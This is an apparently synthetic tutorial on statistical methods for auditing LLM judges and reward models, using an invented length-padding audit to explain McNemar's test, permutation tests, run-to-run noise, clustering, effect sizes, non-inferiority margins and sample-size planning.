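A judge that loses 24 verdicts and gains none has almost certainly responded to the padding. If it loses 104 and gains 80, the same net loss of 24 could well be chance. The unpaired test overstates the evidence in the second case, so ignoring the pairing is not always the cautious choice. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, likewise explains that the ordinary chi-squared test assumes independent observations, while McNemar's test uses the pairs in which the two outcomes differ.

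### Three tests for numerical scores

Suppose the judge in the invented audit were a reward model that scores each answer separately. Padding the worse answer would not affect the better answer's score, so the auditor could use a single number per question, d, defined as the worse answer's score with padding minus its score without. If the judge favoured length, d would tend to be positive.

The paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error. If d̄ is the average of n differences and s is their standard deviation, then

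t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The p-value comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the differences are independent and that their average is approximately normal. With 400 differences, the average is usually close to normal even when the individual differences are not, unless a few extreme values dominate. With 15 differences, the auditor has to assume much more about their distribution.

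The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. The auditor drops any zeros, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the differences are independent and symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference, which determines how the sum varies by chance. An extreme difference can't dominate the result because it only gets the highest rank. But a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 will produce many zeros and tied ranks, so the auditor needs to use corrections or a permutation version of the test.

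The sign-flip permutation test keeps the actual sizes of the differences but doesn't assume that they are normal:

1. Calculate the average difference d̄.
2. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability, and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat step 2 B times, for example 9,999 times.
4. Count the repetitions, c, in which the new average is at least as far from zero as d̄.
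5. Report p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

It also assumes that the differences are independent and symmetric around zero. Reward Auditor uses a permutation test on paired scores.

These tests can give quite different answers. Suppose that padding raises the scores of seven answers by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and lowers the score of an eighth by 2.0. With only eight differences, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns, so the auditor can check all of them instead of drawing at random:

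| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test on the average | Signs and sizes | 0.86 |
| Paired t-test | Signs and sizes | 0.76 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Signs and ranks | 0.20 |
| Sign test | Signs only | 0.07 |

The sign test in the last row applies the coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test to seven rises and one fall. None of the results is significant at 0.05, but the strength of the evidence depends on the claim. The first two tests are appropriate for a claim about the average score, and they give almost no evidence of an effect. The average rise is only 0.1 because one large fall cancels most of the seven small rises. The sign test is more relevant to a claim that padding usually raises the score. The auditor should decide which claim matters before looking at the data.

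Arawjo generally prefers tests that do not assume a normal distribution, because scores in AI evaluations are rarely normal. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He also warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a language model's raw scores. That warning is about studies that use the judge's scores to measure quality, for instance to show that one writing tool produces better essays than another. An audit examines the scores themselves, so testing them is legitimate. A significant change in score shows that the judge responded to the edit, but researchers need reference labels to tell whether the response was an error.

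### Why the sign-flip test needs symmetry

The sign-flip test compares the observed average difference with the averages that result from changing the signs of individual differences, which it treats as equally likely under the null hypothesis. They are equally likely only if each difference is distributed symmetrically around zero, so that +0.3 is as likely as −0.3 and +2 as likely as −2, which is a stronger condition than an average of zero.

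Suppose that, across the population, padding raises the score by 0.1 for nine answers in ten and lowers it by 0.9 for the tenth, so the average effect is zero. An auditor who draws ten answers has a 35% chance of getting none whose score falls (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). All ten differences are then +0.1. Only two of the 1,024 sign patterns give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 0.002. As a test of the average, the procedure would give a false alarm at least 35% of the time instead of 5%.

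A larger sample solves this problem for the sign-flip test and the t-test, because it will include roughly the right share of large falls. But it makes the problem worse for the Wilcoxon test. Nine tenths of the differences are still positive, and the higher ranks of the few negative ones don't make up for their small number, so with enough answers the test will almost always be significant. That result would correctly show that the differences are not symmetric around zero, but reporting it as a rise in the average score would be wrong.

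Symmetry follows from the strict null hypothesis that padding has no effect of any kind on the judge. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, this hypothesis makes the padded and unpadded scores interchangeable, and swapping them only reverses the sign of d. But many reward models return practically the same score every time they process the same text, so a single clearly non-zero difference disproves the strict hypothesis without a test. For these models, the useful null hypothesis is that the edit's accidental effects raise scores as often, and by as much, as they lower them. This is an assumption about the population of answers, and a plot of the differences can show whether it is badly wrong.

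Right-or-wrong verdicts avoid the difficulty because each difference can only be +1, 0 or −1, so the distribution is symmetric if gains and losses are equally common. Random sign changes leave the 336 unchanged verdicts at zero and give each of the 64 flips an equal chance of being +1 or −1. The sign-flip test on verdicts is therefore the exact version of McNemar's test. With B = 9,999, the expected p-value for the invented example is about 0.004.

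### Why the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value is estimated by (c + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of random repetitions and c is the number of those at least as extreme as the observed result. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using c / B instead makes false alarms too common. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed average and the B random ones are B + 1 values from the same distribution, so the observed one is equally likely to take any place in the order from largest to smallest. The probability that c or fewer random values match or exceed it is therefore (c + 1) / (B + 1).

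With B = 100, the two formulas give these values:

| Repetitions at least as extreme (c) | c / B | (c + 1) / (B + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0594 |

When B is 100, an auditor who uses c / B with a threshold of 0.05 will declare significance whenever c is 5 or less. Under the null hypothesis this happens in 6 cases out of 101, or 5.9% of the time. With the corrected formula, c has to be 4 or less, which happens 5.0% of the time. The relative excess is much larger for strict thresholds. With a threshold of 0.001, c / B is significant only when c is 0, which happens in 1 case out of 101, about ten times as often as it should. An auditor who tests many conditions and corrects for their number will often need thresholds this low, and a p-value of zero will stay significant however many tests the auditor corrects for.

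*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves, under fairly general conditions, that the corrected formula is exact when the random sign patterns all differ from each other and from the observed one. In practice, software draws patterns without checking for repeats, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give the example of two groups of five, which allow only 252 different arrangements. If none of 100 random draws is as extreme as the observed result, the exact p-value is 0.0080 and the formula gives 0.0099. With 400 pairs, there are so many possible patterns that repeats practically never occur. With eight differences, the auditor can list all 256 patterns, and the count needs no correction because the list already includes the observed pattern.

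The test is still valid with a small B, but it wastes information. With B = 100, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, however strong the evidence. If the complete list of patterns would give a p-value of 0.04, estimates from 100 random patterns have a standard error of about 0.02, so a second run could easily fall on the other side of 0.05. With 9,999 patterns, the standard error is 0.002. The extra repetitions only require arithmetic on scores the auditor already has, so there is little reason to use as few as 100.

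### Verdicts that change without any edit

The invented judge flipped on 64 of 400 pairs, or 16%. That is less striking given how often judges change their verdicts on identical input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* gave two OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words.) The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but it was above 20% on about 28% of the questions and reached 56% on one.

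The 13.6% is not directly comparable with the 16%, though, because flip rate in that study means the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The probability that two runs disagree is at least as high and usually higher. If 10% of runs go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The study's answers were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which pushes the 13.6% up. So does randomly varying their order between runs, because position bias may cause some of the flips. Even so, a flip rate of 16% after padding is well within what a noisy judge might produce without padding.

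*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same input, which is closer to the measure in the example. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a different verdict. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each with the temperature at zero and the order of the answers fixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict between runs 4.9% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates ranged from about 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. In an audit of 400 pairs, Haiku's rate would produce about one flip every two audits, and a rate of 10% would produce 40 flips. Because the rates vary this much, the auditor can't subtract a general noise level from the 64 flips and has to measure the noise for the judge in question.

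McNemar's test doesn't require that measurement, because noise alone produces losses and gains equally often on average. Suppose that padding has no effect and that the judge gets a certain pair right with probability q on any run. The probability that it is right the first time and wrong the second is q(1 − q), and the probability of the reverse is the same. This holds for every pair, however easy or difficult. The evidence against the judge in the example is therefore the imbalance of 44 to 20, not the total of 64.

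Noise makes a real weakness harder to detect because it adds roughly equal numbers of losses (L) and gains (G). This leaves L − G about the same but increases L + G, which lowers the statistic.

Gains and losses also stop balancing if the auditor tests only the pairs that the judge got right at first, as robustness audits sometimes do. In the example, that would leave 320 pairs, with 44 losses and no possible gains. A noisy judge would get some of those pairs wrong on a second run even if nothing changed, because it was right on some of them by luck. The auditor should keep all 400 pairs, or use one run to select the pairs and then compare new runs with and without padding.

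Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but does not always remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini split its ten verdicts evenly on one question. The usual explanation is that computing services process many requests together, which slightly changes the rounding of the calculations. Ayyagari mentions this hypothesis but does not test it.

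A more repeatable judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran each setting ten times. When a Qwen model compared pairs of answers without reasoning first, its consistency score fell from 0.98 at a temperature of 0.01 to 0.96 at 1.0 and 0.84 at 3.0, while its agreement with human verdicts changed little, from 0.61 to 0.62 and 0.59. When the model reasoned before its verdict, consistency at the highest temperature fell to 0.66 and more than a third of its outputs were errors. An auditor should therefore use the temperature and prompt the judge will use in practice, even if other settings would give a cleaner test.

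### Repeated runs are not new items

Running the judge several times helps with noise, as long as the auditor doesn't count the repeats as additional items. Suppose the auditor runs every pair five times in each condition, and the judge gives the same verdict each time. The 44 losses become 220 and the 20 gains become 100. McNemar's statistic rises from 9 to 45, and the p-value falls from 0.003 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But the auditor has learned nothing more about how padding affects other questions, because the extra verdicts are copies. If the judge's verdicts vary between runs, each repeat adds some information, but much less than a new question would.

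Items that share a prompt cause a similar problem. If the 400 pairs came from 100 questions with four pairs each, the judge's response to padding might depend on the question, for instance because padding is harder to recognise in an essay than in a calculation. Four flips on one question would then be weaker evidence than four flips on separate questions. A standard formula for the resulting increase in variance is

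1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between differences in the same group. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and 400 pairs carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. In the example, z would fall from 3.0 to about 2.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.03. The same applies to several padded versions of one answer.

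The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each question before testing. For each question, the auditor calculates the share of correct verdicts with and without padding and subtracts one from the other. This leaves one difference per question, suitable for a t-test or a sign-flip test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* similarly tests for position bias using the majority verdicts on 29 questions, rather than 1,450 separate verdicts, and reports a p-value of 0.024.

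Averages keep more information than majority votes. If the judge is right in all five runs without padding and in three of five with it, the average falls from 1 to 0.6, but the majority verdict doesn't change. Majority votes can also take many runs to settle. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. Even 50 runs were not enough on the more difficult questions.

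More runs are useful only up to a point. For n questions with K runs in each condition, the variance of the average difference is

(V_questions + V_runs / K) / n

where V_questions is how much the true effect of padding varies between questions, and V_runs is the variance that the judge's randomness adds to a single difference. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. For the scores in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the standard deviation between runs on the same question was about 0.60 points out of 10. A difference between two single scores would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.85 from noise alone, and averaging five runs on each side would reduce it to 0.38.

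Ayyagari's results suggest that too few questions is often a bigger limitation than too few runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of ten models was fairly stable across the ten runs, with the same models in the top one, three and five every time. But four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate statistically, which he attributes mainly to the limited number of questions.

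He measures this uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates new samples by redrawing from the existing data. Each of 20,000 repetitions draws prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keeps both models' results on each prompt together. It then picks one of the ten runs for each prompt, because a published ranking normally relies on a single run. An auditor could use the same method to compare padded and unpadded answers instead of two models. But Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, because they were often unreliable in his simulations.

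Clustered standard errors allow the auditor to keep all the individual differences. The calculation first adds up the deviations from the overall average within each question, then squares these totals and sums them:

SE = √[ Σ over questions (sum of (d − d̄) within the question)² ] / N

where N is the total number of differences. If the differences for one question tend to move together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows accordingly. The method needs at least a few dozen questions to be reliable. In a sign-flip test, the equivalent is to change the signs of all the differences for one question together.

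A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a simple version is

log-odds of a right verdict = α + β × (1 if padded, 0 if not) + u

where u is a separate value for each question, drawn from a normal distribution, which represents how easy that question is for the judge. The test is whether β differs from zero. With several runs per question, the model also needs a term that lets the effect of padding vary between questions. Without it, the model treats the runs as independent evidence about the average effect and repeats the mistake of counting copies as new items.

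Soumik fits a mixed model of this kind alongside McNemar's test. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged each pair in both orders, with a scoring guide and written reasoning, its agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points (p < 0.0001). For data like his, with one verdict per item and condition, the mixed model adds little to McNemar's test. It is more useful when the auditor wants to estimate the effects of several runs, kinds of padding and subjects together. But it assumes more about the data, and β is a change in log-odds, which most readers find harder to interpret than a loss of six percentage points.

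### Comparing all the outputs for one item

Every test so far reduces the judge's output to a verdict or a score. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the whole range of texts that a model might write before and after a change to its input. For a judge, this could include the written reasons for its verdicts. The procedure works on one input at a time:

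1. Collect k outputs for the original input and k for the altered one.
2. Convert every output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity between two outputs by the angle between their embeddings.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original outputs, which show how much the model varies anyway.
4. Collect the similarities between original and altered outputs.
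5. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
6. Pool the 2k outputs, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Do this B times and calculate the p-value as (c + 1) / (B + 1).

The null hypothesis is that both inputs produce the same distribution of outputs, in which case it doesn't matter which output came from which input. Each output contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent, and step 6 has to shuffle the outputs instead.

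In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected medical roles to make little difference and roles such as comedian or child to change the answers. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Two of the four other roles had a significant effect on GPT-4, and three had one on GPT-3.5. They conclude that smaller models are less robust, because these did not show the expected pattern. However, one smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did show it, with no significant changes for the medical roles and three for the others.

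The same results show that the divergence is hard to interpret without its p-value. It was 0.27 for both GPT-4 and GPT-2 as a child, but only the GPT-2 result was significant. Even harmless roles typically produced values around 0.2, because two small samples always differ somewhat.

In a second experiment, which is closer to an audit of a judge, Rauba and colleagues changed details in patient descriptions that should not affect advice on heart disease, such as the name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level. They measured how often the test detected each kind of change. Phi-3 did best when the tolerated rate of detecting irrelevant changes was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%. An auditor could likewise test a judge with padding, which should not change its output, and with a factual error, which should.

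This test is less suitable than McNemar's for the claim that a judge favours long answers. It doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a judge that penalises padding and one that rewards it could produce the same result. It can also detect a change in how the judge words its reasons when the verdict stays the same. Rauba and colleagues found that the results depend on the choice of embedding. A significant result applies only to the input tested, however large k is. To support a claim about a population, the auditor would have to repeat the procedure on a sample of items and test the results across items. The method is more useful for examining a single important case, or for finding out whether an edit affects the judge's reasoning in ways that its verdicts don't reveal.

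## Measuring the size of the weakness and planning the sample

In the invented audit, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation for 44 losses against 20 gains. Whether a developer should keep using the judge also depends on how much the padding lowers its accuracy, how precisely 400 pairs can measure that drop, and how large a drop the developer will accept.

### Four measures of the same effect

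Let N be the number of pairs, with L losses and G gains as before. Statisticians call the pairs with a changed verdict discordant pairs. The same 64 flips can produce any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | (L − G) / N | 6 percentage points |
| Flip rate | (L + G) / N | 16% |
| Ratio of discordant pairs | L / G | 2.2 |
| Paired Cohen's d | average difference / standard deviation of the differences | 0.15 |

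The difference in accuracy is the easiest to relate to the judge's work. Its standard error is

√[(L + G) − (L − G)² / N] / N = √(64 − 1.44) / 400 ≈ 0.020

so the 95% confidence interval is 6 points plus or minus 1.96 × 2.0, or about 2 to 10 points. The data are compatible with a minor nuisance and with a serious defect.

The drop in percentage points doesn't account for the starting accuracy. A fall from 80% to 74% raises the number of errors by 30%, whereas a fall from 98% to 92% quadruples it. The drop also leaves out changes that cancel each other. If 104 of 400 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 80 changed from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same six points, although 46% of the verdicts changed.

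The flip rate counts all of those changes, regardless of direction. An auditor needs to compare it with the flip rate from a control run before attributing it to the padding.

The ratio of discordant pairs measures how one-sided the flips are. In the example, losses are 2.2 times as common as gains, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.7. The ratio ignores the verdicts that stayed the same, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Among 400 pairs, 11 losses and 5 gains lower accuracy by 1.5 points, and 110 losses and 50 gains lower it by 15 points, but both give a ratio of 2.2. Noise also pulls the ratio towards 1. If an unstable judge added 20 random flips in each direction to the example, the ratio would fall to 64 / 40 = 1.6, although the padding would still lower accuracy by six points. If there are no gains, the ratio is infinite, even if there is only one loss.

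### Cohen's d and the p-value

Paired Cohen's d divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. In the example, each loss counts as 1, each gain as −1 and each unchanged verdict as 0. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.396, so d is 0.15. Because d has no units, it helps an auditor compare two reward models that score on different scales. Jacob Cohen, who introduced the measure, suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. He had behavioural research in mind, and there is no reason to expect his labels to match the harm a biased judge does.

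Ranking weaknesses by standardized effect size can easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose that padding the worse answer lowers a reward model's confidence in the better answer (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5, a "medium" effect, although hardly any verdict will change. Suppose that for another reward model the average fall is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.40. This could happen if confidence fell by 0.7 on about a quarter of the pairs, rose by 0.7 on about a tenth and stayed the same on the rest. That would be a serious problem, but d is only 0.25. The first model has a larger d because its changes in confidence, though tiny, vary so little.

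Cohen's d also depends on how the auditor ran the judge. If padding raised every score by 0.2 points and the judge were as noisy as those in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, d would be 0.24 with single runs and 0.53 with averages of five runs. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the original scores instead of the standard deviation of the differences. When scores with and without padding have a correlation of 0.95, that version of d is less than a third as large. A report that gives d should therefore state which standard deviation it uses and also give the average difference in the original units.

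People often present d and the p-value as separate evidence, with the p-value showing that an effect is real and d showing that it is large. For the paired t-test, the formulas show why this is wrong:

t = d̄ / (s / √N) = (d̄ / s) × √N = d × √N

In the example, 0.15 × √400 gives a t of 3.0. At a fixed sample size, the p-value and the size of d determine each other. An auditor who reports a weakness only if p is below 0.05 and d is above 0.2 is therefore applying only one effective threshold. With fewer than about 100 items, every significant effect has a d above 0.2, and with more than that, every d above 0.2 is significant. The average difference in accuracy or score does add information, because it is in the original units, which t and d both leave out.

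### Ten significant results of different sizes

The same problem occurs when a test compares several judges at once. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the questions in two benchmarks and then score all the answers, including their own. MT-Bench has 80 general questions, each with a follow-up, scored from 1 to 10. MindEval has 50 simulated conversations about mental health, scored from 1 to 5. Each model answered every MT-Bench question ten times and held every MindEval conversation five times.

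For each model's answers, they tested whether the scores depended on which judge gave them. The test is an analysis of variance. Its statistic, F, compares the variation between the judges' average scores with the variation that remains after allowing for differences between judges and between answers. All ten tests gave p-values below 0.001, which might suggest ten equally strong results. But F and its two degrees of freedom, df₁ and df₂, also determine what share of the variance the judges account for, leaving aside the differences between answers:

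share = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

With five judges, df₁ is 4. The value of df₂ is 3,196 for MT-Bench and 996 for MindEval, which gives these shares:

| Model that wrote the answers | F, MT-Bench | Share | F, MindEval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 638.2 | 44% | 1,029.5 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 445.8 | 36% | 1,280.1 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 601.7 | 43% | 200.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 659.2 | 45% | 458.0 | 65% |
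| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 514.9 | 39% | 788.9 | 76% |

The shares range from 36% to 84%. F is no better a guide to them than the p-value, because it grows with the number of answers. Llama's F on MT-Bench and Gemini's on MindEval are almost equal, but the shares are 36% and 65%. GPT-5.2's F of 200.1 on MindEval and Qwen's F of 638.2 on MT-Bench correspond to practically the same share. With as many answers as MT-Bench provided, a share of only 0.6% would have been enough for a p-value below 0.001. (The test also treats ten answers to one question as independent, which makes the p-values too small, but this hardly matters with F values in the hundreds.)

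Judges can account for a large share of the variance without doing much harm. They account for more of it on MindEval than on MT-Bench, but they agree more on MindEval about which model is best. Four of the five judges put the models in the same order on MindEval. On MT-Bench, three different models came first, depending on the judge. If a strict judge is equally strict with every model, it lowers all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged.

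When ranking models, it helps to compare the judges' disagreements with the gaps between the models' scores. On MT-Bench, one judge's average was typically 0.6 to 1.0 points from the average of all five, while the top three models had overall averages of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61. A judge slightly more lenient with one of them than with the others could easily change the order. More questions would not help, because they reduce the noise in a judge's average but not its leniency. When Zhu and colleagues drew repeated samples and used a single judge for each, the winner differed from the panel's winner about half the time, even with ten times as many scores per question. Rotating the five judges across the answers cancelled their average differences and reduced the rate of differing winners to 0.2% at the largest sample size, but it can't remove a bias that all five share.

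### Larger than zero or larger than the margin

The auditor in the example set a margin of three percentage points before the test. The observed loss of six points is larger than the margin and is significant (p = 0.003), but these results don't show that the true loss is more than three points. The p-value was calculated against the null hypothesis of no loss, and the six-point loss is an estimate that might be several points too high.

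To support the claim, the auditor has to test the null hypothesis that the loss is three points or less:

z = (observed loss − margin) / standard error = (6 − 3) / 1.98 = 1.5

The claim is only about losses above the margin, so the test is one-sided, and the p-value is about 0.065. With a margin of five points, z is 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.3. The audit gives strong evidence of some loss, suggestive evidence of a loss above three points, and almost no evidence of a loss above five.

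Checking significance and then comparing the estimate with the margin produces many false claims. Suppose the true loss from padding equals the margin of three points, so a claim that it is larger is false. With 400 pairs and a flip rate of 16%, a result is significant if the observed loss is at least 3.9 points, so about 32% of audits will lead to the false claim. Collecting more data makes this worse. With 1,600 pairs, practically any observed loss above three points is significant, so half of all audits will lead to the false claim. A test against the margin would limit these false claims to 5% of audits, whatever the sample size.

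Confidence intervals make the same comparison visible. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so it matches a one-sided test at 0.05. Here are five possible audits, with a margin of three points:

| Pairs | Losses | Gains | Loss of accuracy, with 90% interval (points) | McNemar p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44 | 20 | 6.0 (2.7 to 9.3) | 0.003 | A loss, perhaps above the margin |
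| 10,000 | 860 | 740 | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) | 0.003 | A loss, but below the margin |
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 2.0 (−4.6 to 8.6) | 0.62 | Nothing either way |
| 1,600 | 132 | 124 | 0.5 (−1.1 to 2.1) | 0.62 | Any loss is below the margin |
| 1,600 | 176 | 80 | 6.0 (4.4 to 7.6) | 0.000000002 | A loss above the margin |

Two of these audits have a p-value of 0.003 and two have a p-value of 0.62, but audits with the same p-value lead to different conclusions. An auditor who reported only "significant" or "not significant" would raise an alarm about the judge tested on 10,000 pairs, whose weakness is tolerable, and might clear the judge tested on 100 pairs, which could be losing more than eight points.

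### Showing that a loss is tolerable

An ordinary test can't show that a judge is sound, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that padding lowers accuracy by at least the margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that any loss is smaller than the margin. For the audit with 132 losses and 124 gains, z = (3 − 0.5) / 1.0 = 2.5 and the one-sided p-value is 0.006. With only 9 losses and 7 gains among 100 pairs, z is 0.25 and the p-value is 0.4, so the test doesn't rule out a loss as large as the margin.

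An equivalence test suits auditors who care about changes in both directions. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss of three points or more and one against a gain of three points or more. The judge passes if both are significant, that is, if the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The audit with 132 losses and 124 gains also passes this test, but that shows only that the padding makes little difference to overall accuracy. 16% of the verdicts still flipped, and without a control run nobody knows how many of those flips were noise.

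Pouget (2025) uses non-inferiority testing for a related problem, checking a classifier's accuracy on a user's new data when that data has no correct labels. The method, called the suitability filter, estimates the probability that the classifier is right on each item in a labelled test set and in the user's data, then compares the two sets of estimates. The null hypothesis is that accuracy on the user's data is lower than on the test set by more than a chosen margin. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the classifier counts as suitable for that data. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "unsuitable", because failing to show that accuracy is adequate does not prove that it is poor.

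A developer could use this approach to check whether a judge validated on English answers is safe to use on a new set of answers in another language. The result would depend heavily on the estimated probabilities, which may be too high if the judge is just as confident when it is wrong about the new answers. The filter may then pass the judge. Pouget allows for such errors by correcting the margin, but finding out how large they are probably requires at least some labels. The two datasets also contain different items, so the comparison is unpaired and would usually need more data than an audit that shows the judge each item twice.

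The main experiments with the filter use a margin of zero. With that margin, if a classifier is exactly as accurate on the user's data as on the test set, a test at the 0.05 level will find it suitable only about 5% of the time. To pass regularly, it would have to be *more* accurate on the user's data. A small positive margin makes more sense for most judges.

With a margin as wide as ten points, the invented judge would pass a non-inferiority test (p ≈ 0.02), even though the same data show a significant loss of accuracy. Both results are correct, because the judge does lose accuracy when the worse answer is padded, but probably by less than ten points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on why the developer chose ten points, so the auditor should record the reasons along with the margin.

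### How many pairs the audit needs

For McNemar's test with a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the required number of pairs is approximately

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ² ≈ 7.85 × f / δ²

where f is the flip rate and δ is the true loss of accuracy that the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. The flip rate matters because every flip adds to the variance of the difference.

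In the example, f is 0.16. To detect a loss of three points, the auditor would need 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 1,400 pairs. Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest loss that 400 pairs can detect with 80% power:

δ ≈ 2.8 × √(0.16 / 400) = 0.056

So the audit had a good chance of detecting a loss of 5.6 points or more, but only a 32% chance of detecting a three-point loss and about an 8% chance of detecting a one-point loss. Since the developer cared about losses above three points, 400 pairs were too few.

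| Flip rate | Pairs to detect a loss of 6 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 170 | 700 | 6,300 |
| 16% | 350 | 1,400 | 12,600 |
| 32% | 700 | 2,800 | 25,100 |

The number of pairs needed is proportional to the flip rate, and it quadruples when the loss to be detected halves. If much of the flip rate is noise, averaging several runs of the judge can lower it and so reduce the number of questions needed, up to the limits described earlier.

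Detecting a loss is also easier than showing that it exceeds the margin. If padding really causes a six-point loss, 350 pairs will usually be enough to show that there is a loss. Showing that the loss exceeds a three-point margin means detecting the three-point difference between them, which takes about 1,100 pairs for a one-sided test with the same power. If the true loss is only slightly above the margin, no realistic sample will be enough.

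For numerical scores, the formula becomes N ≈ 7.85 / d². Detecting the uniform reduction of 0.01 described earlier, which has a d of 0.5, would take just over 30 items, while detecting the much more harmful reduction of 0.10 would take about 125. An auditor who plans a sample around a "medium" d may therefore detect trivial effects and miss serious ones. It is better to start from the smallest change in accuracy or score that would matter to the user and estimate the standard deviation separately.

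The auditor needs an estimate of the flip rate before the audit begins, usually from a pilot on pairs that won't be part of the test. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 8 of 50 pairs flip, the estimate is 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%, and the number of pairs needed to detect a three-point loss could be from 700 to 2,500. One solution is to check the total number of flips partway through the audit and extend the sample if necessary, without looking at the split between losses and gains. This has very little effect on the rate of false alarms because the total doesn't show which way the result is going. Adding pairs until the p-value falls below 0.05 would raise that rate considerably.

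Soumik reports a minimum detectable effect, which few evaluations do. He puts it at 4 to 5 percentage points for his comparisons on 400 pairs, assuming 40 to 50 flipped verdicts per comparison. But the nine comparisons in his table of McNemar tests had between 35 and 95 flips, so the smallest detectable effect ranged from about 4 to 7 points. When GPT-4o used the combination of methods that had helped Claude Sonnet 4, 81 verdicts flipped, 42 to right and 39 to wrong. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.2. If the methods really improved GPT-4o's accuracy by five points, the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. Soumik rightly warns that his non-significant results mean "no evidence of effect" at that sample size and don't show that the methods have no effect.

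Some researchers calculate power after the fact, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. This adds no information, because the result depends only on the p-value. For example, an effect that just reaches p = 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects the data don't rule out.

### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

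An audit with low power may miss real effects, and it tends to overestimate the ones it detects. In a small sample, only a large observed effect can be significant. If the true effect is smaller than the minimum needed for significance, every significant estimate will be too large.

Suppose that padding costs three points and that 16% of verdicts flip. With 100 pairs, an observed loss has to be about eight points to be significant. No audit of that size can both observe the true loss and find it significant. Over many audits, the results would look roughly like this:

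| Pairs | Share of audits with a significant result | Average size of the significant effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 9.8 |
| 400 | 32% | 5.2 |
| 1,400 | 80% | 3.4 |

The average over all audits, significant or not, would still be three points. The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant ones, as auditors do when they publish only the weaknesses they find. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014) call it a type M error, for magnitude. They also describe type S errors, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. With 100 pairs, about 3% of the significant results in this example would be type S errors, in which padding appears to *improve* the judge's accuracy.

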